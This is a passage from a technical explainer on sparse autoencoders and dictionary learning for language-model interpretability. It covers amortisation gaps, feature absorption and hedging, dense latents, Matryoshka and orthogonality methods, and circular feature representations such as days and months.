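TopK also loses one of the two active features, and which one depends on how it breaks the tie. A higher threshold for f4 would remove the false positive from the other two, but only if the strengths were fixed.

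Learning a different reading direction for f4 doesn't help either. Suppose the latent for f4 switches on when w·x exceeds a threshold. It has to stay off for every pair drawn from e1, e2 and e3, however strong or weak. Strong pairs rule out a positive w·e1, w·e2 or w·e3, and weak pairs rule out a negative threshold. But w·f4 is the sum of those three dot products divided by √3, so it can't be positive, and the latent never switches on. The iterative methods can succeed because they account for how much of the activation e1 and e2 already explain, whereas a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder computes each latent independently of the others.

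### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between an encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. "Amortised" inference means training an encoder once instead of solving for each input's code separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a ReLU encoder always has this gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

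The proof assumes that the encoder returns exact coefficients for every sparse code and derives a contradiction. Let r_ij be the amount that feature j, at strength 1, adds to latent i's input. When features i and j are both active, latent i must output the coefficient c_i, just as it does when feature i is active alone. The ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so r_ij must be zero whenever i and j differ. The m × m matrix of these amounts therefore has nonzero entries along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is m. But the inputs are a linear function of a d-dimensional activation, so the rank is at most d, which is smaller than m.

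The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible code, so an encoder could still find the right features most of the time, as the earlier high-probability results for thresholded dot products suggest. O'Neill and colleagues first examined how large the gap is in practice using synthetic data.

The experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The score was the average correlation between the true and recovered coefficients, after matching each feature to a latent. Among encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a standard SAE encoder. In a larger version of this test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time, the gap was slightly wider. When each method was given the true dictionary, optimising the code separately for each activation did best. When neither the codes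 nor the dictionary were given, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods.

They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of text. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each dictionary and scored from 0 to 1 how well the descriptions predicted when the latents were active.

| Way of finding codes | Normalised error | Active latents | Unused latents | Median interpretability score |
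|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE encoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| 100 steps of iterative inference | 0.070 | 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The iterative method had the highest error, but it also used about half as many latents as the standard encoder, so their errors aren't directly comparable. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised it for this scale. The encoder with a hidden layer had the lowest error and scored highest on interpretability, which they could not fully explain.

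A common argument for simple encoders is that a powerful encoder might find features that the language model doesn't use, whereas a feature that a linear readout can detect is at least easy for the model's next layer to detect. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activations come out of many rounds of nonlinear computation. But their interpretability test only checks whether a description predicts a latent's activity, not whether the model uses the feature.

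### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit. At each step, the encoder computes the dot product of every atom with the residual, picks the atom with the largest dot product, and subtracts that atom's contribution from the residual. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it doesn't refit the earlier coefficients. Training adjusts the dictionary through all of these steps.

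Because this encoder doesn't refit earlier coefficients, it gets the four-feature example wrong even with the true dictionary. For x = e1 + e2, it picks f4 at 1.155, then e1 and e2 at 0.333 each. No atom then has a positive dot product with the residual, so the process stops with a squared error of 0.44. Barin-Pacela and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. If two active atoms overlap, the encoder attributes part of the second one's contribution to the first one it picks and never corrects this.

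If the method may also pick features with negative dot products, the error goes to zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the known result that matching pursuit eventually captures everything in an activation that the dictionary can represent. In this example, though, it converges to the code √3 f4 − e3.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on activations from four vision models, using 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. It explained more variance than standard SAEs at similar sparsity on all four models. Its error also kept falling when they allowed more active latents than in training, whereas a TopK SAE's error could rise. A user can therefore change the number of active latents without retraining.

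Its dictionary atoms overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the atoms it chose for any one activation overlapped less. This makes sense for a sequential method, because after it subtracts one atom, a similar atom matches little of what remains. Costa and colleagues designed it mainly for features arranged in hierarchies, where one feature implies another, and they don't claim it is better in general.

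### A poor encoder or a poor dictionary?

A better encoder can't help much if the dictionary atoms are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to separate errors in the encoder from errors in the dictionary. During training, the first feature appeared only alongside features from one half of the dictionary. At test time it appeared with features from the other half, so every combination that contained it was new.

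With the true dictionary, FISTA was highly accurate up to 10,000 features, the largest size tested. A classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate at detecting whether the first feature was strongly active, so the activations did contain this information. The standard SAEs did much worse, and replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping their dictionaries made little difference. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions.

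More training data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active at a time, the codes found by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates became more accurate as samples were added. Their correlation with the true coefficients rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 by 1,000 samples. But this method also failed on larger problems. With 5,000 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its codes were no better than those of the SAEs.

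These results are compatible with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that better inference helped when the dictionary was correct. In the experiments here, better inference couldn't compensate for incorrect dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary at scale is the main unsolved problem.

It is less clear whether SAEs trained on language models have the same problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise properties of a text from Gemma-2-2B activations. The classifiers averaged 95.8% with their dictionary-learning method and 94.6% with a TopK SAE, each with 16,384 atoms, compared with 95.6% with the raw activations. These differences are small, and the test didn't hold out any combinations of features.

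Valentin and colleagues found that their faster K-SVD performed about as well as SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and they obtained similar results on vision models. They took the similar scores from two very different algorithms as evidence that SAEs find strong solutions. But the synthetic experiments with 5,000 features show that two algorithms can also score similarly because both have failed to find the right atoms, and scores on real data alone can't show which explanation is correct.

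### Choosing the size, the sparsity and the data

In 2022, before SAEs were a standard tool for studying language models, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested how much the settings matter. They generated synthetic activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. It recovered almost all of the original directions, which somewhat surprised them.

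The method recovered features over almost a tenfold range of L1 penalties, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary did only slightly worse. But larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the two have to be chosen together. The researchers also applied the method to a language model with 31 million parameters, but the results looked so different from those on synthetic data that they couldn't confirm they had found the model's features. Sharkey suspected that part of the problem was too little training data.

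**Dictionary size.** Researchers usually choose a multiple of the number of dimensions, such as the 22-fold expansion that O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2 or the 25-fold one in the vision experiments. OpenAI has trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The choice depends partly on memory, since a full dictionary stores d numbers for every atom. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduced the number of stored values by allowing each atom only a few nonzero entries, at positions fixed before training. With seven entries per atom, the dictionary for Qwen2.5-3B stored 293 times fewer learned values. When its reconstructions replaced the model's activations, it preserved 84% as much of the model's ability to predict text as the full dictionary did.

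Large dictionaries often contain latents that never activate. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, counts a latent as inactive after 256,000 training tokens without a positive value. An extra loss term then trains up to 64 of these latents to produce a separate reconstruction, so that they can become active again. O'Neill and colleagues instead reset unused latents to random directions every 15,000 steps.

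With TopK, the user sets the number of active latents directly, and both *D-Scope* and the main experiment of Mendoza-Smith use 64. With an L1 penalty, the user sets λ and finds out afterwards how many latents are active. TopK is easier to control, but it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated activations. A wrong setting can also distort the atoms, particularly when some features are correlated.

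A feature that never occurs in the training text can't get its own atom, and a rare one may have too few examples to be learned. If a feature appears on one token in a million, O'Neill and colleagues' 406 million training tokens would contain about 400 examples of it. The main experiment in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used 200,000 training tokens, which would most likely contain none.

Larger dictionaries also require more data. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples that is proportional to m², where m is the number of atoms, when the coefficients and noise are Gaussian. More noise raises the bound, and features that the dictionary misses count as noise.

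### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) presents an alternative that places the sparsity elsewhere. It decomposes the activations inside a language model's MLP layers. Each entry of such an activation vector is one neuron's output, and the layer combines these outputs into an update to the residual stream.

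The method approximates a matrix of activations A, with one column per token, as A ≈ ZY. The columns of Z are the features, each a weighted combination of neurons, and Y holds the coefficients. Only Y has to be nonnegative, so the method can handle the negative MLP activations found in many models, which ordinary NMF cannot. Training alternates between updating Z and Y. To limit how many neurons make up each feature, it keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero. An SAE instead limits how many features are active in each activation.

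This extra step is important because requiring only the coefficients to be nonnegative allows more solutions than ordinary NMF does. Ordinary NMF recovered e1 and e2 from the activations (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), but when features can have negative entries, the directions of (1, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1, 0) also fit perfectly. For example, (1,0,0) is 1.33 times the first vector plus 0.67 times the second. Keeping only the largest entry of each feature would favour e1 and e2, but in a real network this preference helps only if the true features involve few neurons.

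Shafran and colleagues compared their features with SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. In one test, a language model described each feature, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. Overall, the features did about as well as public SAEs trained on the outputs of the same layers, and better than SAEs of equal size trained on the same small dataset. The comparison with the equal-size SAEs is less informative because Shafran and colleagues had trouble training them and think more tuning would improve them.

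The second test, on the Llama and Gemma models, measured steering with the same prompt and the same kind of ratings as the mixture experiments. Each feature's score was its best across seven strengths in both directions. The factorisation did better than the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though that method uses labelled examples.

The number of features may explain some of this advantage. The steering test used a factorisation with only 100 features, which probably cover broad, common concepts. The public SAE latents were a random sample from much larger dictionaries, which may include many narrow concepts that are harder to express in a short continuation.

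The method stands out most for showing which neurons a feature uses, which an SAE trained on the residual stream does not show directly. Features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day had its own neurons as well. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the model's scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others.

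Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons. Their results therefore don't show whether the method can recover features in superposition. They also note that different starting values may lead to different features.

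## When features are common, correlated or nested

Sparse methods choose between dictionaries by how many features each needs to rebuild the activations, or how strong those features have to be. This was the right test for "cat" and "car", which occurred rarely and independently. It can select the wrong dictionary when one feature implies another, when features tend to occur together, when a feature is active much of the time, or when the researcher allows too few active latents.

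### Nested features

Suppose two perpendicular features, a and b, always have strength 1 when active, and b occurs only together with a, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". In 70% of activations a is active alone, and in the other 30% both are active. The true dictionary has a mean L1 penalty of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.30. A second dictionary replaces b with the merged direction (a + b)/√2. An activation with both features is √2 times this one atom, so the mean penalty falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.414 = 1.12. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the wrong one has the lower L1 penalty. It also uses fewer active atoms, an average of 1 against 1.3. The same problem remains when b is rarer. If a share p of activations contains both features, the mean L1 penalty is 1 + p for the true dictionary and about 1 + 0.41p for the merged one.

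An SAE can easily learn the wrong dictionary. Its first latent computes the dot product of x with a − b, which is 1 for a and 0 for a + b. The second computes √2 times the dot product of x with b, which is 0 for a and √2 for a + b. The first latent's decoder direction is still a, so the direction alone doesn't reveal that the latent switches off whenever b is present. If the feature strengths vary, the latent may only weaken. For example, 2a + b becomes 1 times a plus √2 times the merged atom, and the coefficients sum to 2.41 instead of 3.

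In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, one active 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, its latent learned the sum of the two, and the latent for the common feature switched off whenever that rare feature was active. The SAE still learned the two remaining features correctly.

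They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE latent appeared to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect, which shows that the earlier effect depended on this component.

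To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly even though all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent, with some alignment to the probe, had a much larger causal effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably misses many cases, because it ignores main latents that only weaken and features that several latents absorb together. It also covers only first-letter features, and it doesn't work in Gemma's last layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

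Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting because an absorbed feature has exceptions that are hard to predict. In ordinary splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one of the Gemma SAEs had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This needn't be a problem, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

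With enough spare latents, a dictionary can merge even independent features. Suppose every activation contains one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all six features are perpendicular and have strength 1. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, give an L1 penalty of 2 per activation. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", give only 1.41. Widening a dictionary can therefore make it sparser but less faithful to the underlying features.

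### Correlated features in a small dictionary

The opposite problem arises when a dictionary has too few atoms. In the example with a and b, an SAE with only one atom and no offset has a mean squared error of 0.30 if the atom points along a. Tilting the atom 20° towards b lowers the error to 0.19. The tilted atom represents neither feature correctly, but it recovers some of b in the activations that contain both.

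Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this effect with single-latent SAEs and two perpendicular features, f1 and f2. Most of their findings can be explained by a short calculation. Suppose the latent is active exactly when f1 is. The SAE's offset can supply the average amount of f2 present when f1 is absent. If the average is different when f1 is present, the latent's decoder direction has to supply the difference.

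| Relation between the features | Chance of f2 when f1 is present | Chance of f2 when f1 is absent | Amount of f2 mixed into the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs mixed in f2, with the signs shown in the last column. In the independent case, the latent learned f1 alone and the offset contained f2 at strength 0.2, as the calculation predicts. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing for positively correlated features but didn't help with nested or negatively correlated ones. A second latent removed the mixing for features that were correlated but not nested.

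A real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging seems unavoidable. To estimate how much, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If a new latent learned a feature that an old latent had partly contained, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the result was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger SAEs, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

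One new latent responded to links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This fits the account of nested features, though it is a single example.

Changing the dictionary size can't solve both problems, because a larger dictionary has less hedging but more absorption. Absorption shows up mainly as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, but hedging affects both in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal hedging.

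### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough atoms still learns the wrong ones if it is allowed to use too few at a time. In the four-feature example, suppose a researcher sets k = 1 although two features are always active. With both coefficients equal to 1, the best single atom from the true dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.67 on each of the six activations. A different set of four atoms lowers the average error to 0.12. Two of them point along (1,0,1) and e3 + f4. The third lies between e1 + e2 and e1 + f4, and the fourth between e2 + e3 and e2 + f4. All four are at least about 27° from every true feature.

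Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that an SAE can mix correlated features when it is allowed even slightly too few active latents. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so the setting can be a fraction. The data had five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and the first was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE set to 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set it to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. With negative correlations, they gained a negative component instead.

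A larger test had 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 11 active latents recovered them exactly. With a limit of 18 it still learned many correct latents, but with a limit of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so better optimisation wouldn't help.

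Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents and preferring the design with the lower curve. When the number of active latents is set low, this plot would rank the true dictionary below a wrong one. The number of active latents at the start of training also matters. An SAE that started at 20 and moved gradually to the correct 11 recovered the features, but one that started at 2 didn't fully recover them.

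For real models, where the right number of active latents is unknown, they propose training SAEs with several different numbers and computing the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. This average should be higher when latents mix in the same features. In the synthetic data it was lowest at 11, the correct number. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and performance on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

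The figure of 200 is less certain than the finding that the setting matters. On one Gemma layer, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range of settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low. The earlier first-letter tests on Gemma found the clearest latents when about 25–50 were active in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Those tests used different SAEs and a narrower task, so the results don't directly conflict, but the best setting may depend on the feature. At 750 active latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, did better than BatchTopK at high settings.

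### Features that are active much of the time

Some features, such as position in the sentence, are useful on nearly every token. SAEs learn some latents, often called dense latents, that are active on more than 10% of tokens. These are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have treated them as a training fault.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on activations from layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

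Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a counterpart pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. This makes sense if the underlying quantity can be positive or negative, because an SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent both signs. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two latents would be active most of the time.

Several groups of dense latents had an identifiable role. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. In layer 25, about 20% promoted or suppressed next tokens with a particular first letter. Another 40% lay partly in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of these latents changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing random latents did, so they seem to help control the model's confidence.

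In the middle layers, the meaning of some pairs seemed to depend on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked another language model which latent's examples the output resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the answer was "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. If this reading is correct, these directions don't have one fixed meaning, which is a problem for both the additive model and sparsity.

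The retraining test shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace, but it doesn't show that each latent is a feature. If the SAE had blended a group of sparse features into a few dense latents, removing the subspace would remove those features too. Sun and colleagues think such blending probably explains some dense latents, and they had identified roles for fewer than half of them. They also note that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the features inside it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, supports this point. It found that the subspace stayed much the same when training started from different random values but the individual latents did not, which is the same ambiguity that SVD has.

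How to handle dense latents depends on which of these readings is right. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, changed the sparsity penalty to discourage them. A commenter objected that the latents might be axes of a subspace that is active most of the time. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less accurate. Given the retraining results, it seems safer to keep the subspace and treat it as a unit than to remove it with a penalty.

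### When interference helps

Correlations between features affect the method that learns the dictionary, and they may also affect how the network arranges its features. In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise that a network reduces by keeping directions nearly perpendicular and filters out with a nonlinearity. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this account is incomplete when features are correlated.

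If two words always appear together, a small autoencoder could store both along the same direction, each as a vector of length 1/√2, and read each one back with the vector that stores it. When both words are present, each readout gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, giving the correct value of 1. The squared weights add up to 1, instead of 2 for two separate unit directions, so training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the shared direction.

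Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder, with a ReLU at the output, to compress and reconstruct these lists. When they compressed the lists to only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

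With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "Christmas" lay near "December", so when "December" was present, it helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), even though no two were perpendicular.

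Reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depended even more on context. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct it when it appeared alone, but did better in 81% of the real passages that contained it, because interference from related words added to its readout. When those words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU kept the interference from making the output positive. In one 800-dimensional autoencoder, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

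These autoencoders are much simpler than language models. They use the same weights to encode and decode, and their only task is to reconstruct lists of words. But similar clusters and circles appear in language models, and correlations plausibly explain some of them. Others have a different origin, which the next section discusses.

If language models arrange features this way, recovery becomes harder. Guarantees that assume low coherence or random directions apply less well, and hedging is harder to recognise. A latent for "Christmas" that contains some "December" could be either a training error or an accurate copy of the network's own direction. The decoder-cosine test for the number of active latents has a related weakness, since a correct dictionary would also contain overlapping directions.

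### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a training method in which several nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. General features therefore tend to occupy the early latents.

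The example with a and b shows why this works and what its drawback is. Suppose the first latent has to reconstruct the activations alone, again without an offset. If it represents a correctly, its mean squared error is 0.30. With absorption, it is off whenever b is present and misses both features, so its error is 2 × 0.3 = 0.60. The extra loss thus penalizes absorption, but it also encourages hedging, because the tilted direction from earlier has an error of only 0.19.

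*Feature Hedging* confirms this trade-off and proposes giving the smaller parts of the dictionary less weight. In a synthetic test with one parent feature and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part almost cancelled the two errors. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained five nested levels and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. A constant of about 0.75 gave better results than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on classification, feature splitting and one test of removing a concept, and absorption stayed low. Larger constants did better on a second test of concept removal, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. No single weight can balance the two errors for every feature.

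*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be best or close to best at classification and concept removal, and that they continue to perform well as the dictionary grows. But they may not find the same features in another training run or at another sparsity setting.

### Orthogonality penalties

Another approach penalises overlap between atoms directly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss of a TopK SAE. In the example with a and b, this sum is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.5 for the merged one. The merged dictionary has an L1 penalty 0.18 lower, so if the loss contained both penalties, the true dictionary would have the lower loss when the orthogonality weight was above about 0.35 times the L1 weight.

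The penalty also applies to features whose true directions overlap. In the four-feature example, f4 has a squared cosine of 1/3 with each of the other three atoms, so the true dictionary has a penalty of 1. Four directions pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have a penalty of only 0.67. A strong penalty would therefore push the atoms away from the true dictionary, and it could do the same to features like "Christmas" and "December".

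*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a different version that makes each top-level latent's encoder direction perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions. This is meant to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", and would not prevent absorption by itself. The absorbing solution for a and b already satisfies the constraint, because the first encoder direction, a − b, is perpendicular to the merged atom, and the second, b, is perpendicular to a. The design also requires the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as a Matryoshka SAE does, which should discourage absorption.

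*C²R* (2026) criticises an earlier method, OrtSAE, for applying the same penalty to all decoder directions, which could destroy rare features early in training. Its own penalty instead acts on the latents' activity across many inputs. The paper's argument relies on a condition that held for 88% of the absorption pairs examined on Gemma-2-2B, and most of the exceptions had little absorption. Combining the two methods worked better than OrtSAE alone, so they seem to address partly different errors.

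Benchmark gains from orthogonality penalties should be treated with some caution. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a common measure of merged features, which is each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over the dictionary. An orthogonality penalty lowers this number almost by construction, whether or not the new directions are closer to the network's features. Lower absorption on the first-letter task is better evidence, because that test compares latents with labelled properties of the text.

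## When a feature is not a single direction

Most of the methods so far assume that networks represent features linearly, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The word "linear" covers three claims, and different findings bear on each:

| Claim | What it means | Findings that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per feature | A feature always points the same way | Days and months lie on circles, and years lie on a curve |
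| Strength as length | A feature's coefficient measures how strongly it is present | Some small recurrent networks use the coefficient to store a token's position |
| Additivity | An activation is the sum of what its features contribute | Adding products of features improves reconstruction slightly |

The claims that each feature has a single direction and that features add can fail separately. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle in the plane of e1 and e2, with Monday at (1, 0, 0) and Tuesday 51° further round at (0.62, 0.78, 0). The day of the week then has no single direction, but it still adds to other features. If "French" has the direction e3, a French sentence about Tuesday gives (0.62, 0.78, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (0.62, 0.78, 1).

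### Irreducible features

Any two directions span a plane, so it takes more than a plane to show that a feature is two-dimensional. If e1 and e2 are active independently, for example, their activations fill part of a plane, but there is no reason to treat them as one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. They define a feature as a function that assigns a short vector to each input in some set. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the vector's coordinates into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

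1. The two parts are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as a possible example.
2. The inputs fall into two separate groups, and one of the parts is always zero in one group. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius one, if one coordinate is 1, the other has to be 0.

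Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other after the plane is rotated to make this amount as small as possible. The mixture index is the largest share of points close to any one line in the plane, where "close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The mixture index is about 22% for points spread evenly around a circle, and at least 50% for two perpendicular features that each occur half the time and never together.

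To find candidates, the team grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles in GPT-2 Small with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order, and circles of days and months in the language model Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected overall intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

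The researchers ranked 1,000 groups by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index, and the three GPT-2 circles came 9th (days), 15th (years) and 28th (months). When they combined the two indices in another way, the months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out these circles by eye, so the rankings are more a check on the scores than an independent discovery.

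### Do models use the circles?

A model may have a circle in its activations without ever using it. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Four months from January is" and "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 day questions correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 10 and 8, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

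They then changed the day or month in the activations of Llama and Mistral:

1. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle, with each day or month at its expected angle.
2. They moved the activation's position on this circle to that of a different day or month.
3. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other part of the activation could supply the original day or month.
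4. They measured how far the model's output scores shifted from the original answer to the answer for the new day or month.

In early layers, this had almost as much effect as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token with one from a prompt about the new day or month. It usually had more effect than replacing only the first five principal components. The effect disappeared after layers 15–17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

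The plane found through the SAE also worked, shifting the scores in layer 8 of Mistral by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

These results are good evidence that the plane encodes the day in a form the model uses. But the model could have learned a separate response for each of the seven points instead of treating the day as an angle. Two further results make that less likely. When the researchers moved the activation to positions all over the plane, including ones no real day occupies, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In a late layer, "very early on Monday" was also closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was.

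All of this is consistent with additivity. Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which an activation is still a sum of sparse features, but each feature may occupy a few dimensions, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. They found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether few exist, their search missed some, or most have more than two dimensions.

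### Why features form curves

As described in the previous section, a network that compresses lists of words can place the months in a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur together. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer another explanation for such circles, based on what later layers must compute.

In this account, a feature is a set of possible values, such as the years from 1900 to 1999 or the hues on a colour wheel, with a distance between each pair. A feature still contributes a direction multiplied by a strength, but the direction depends on the value. If different values have different directions, and the direction changes continuously with the value, then the directions form a shape, called a feature manifold, with the same topology as the set of values. For example, the directions for a range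 of years form a curve, and those for the hues on a colour wheel form a loop.

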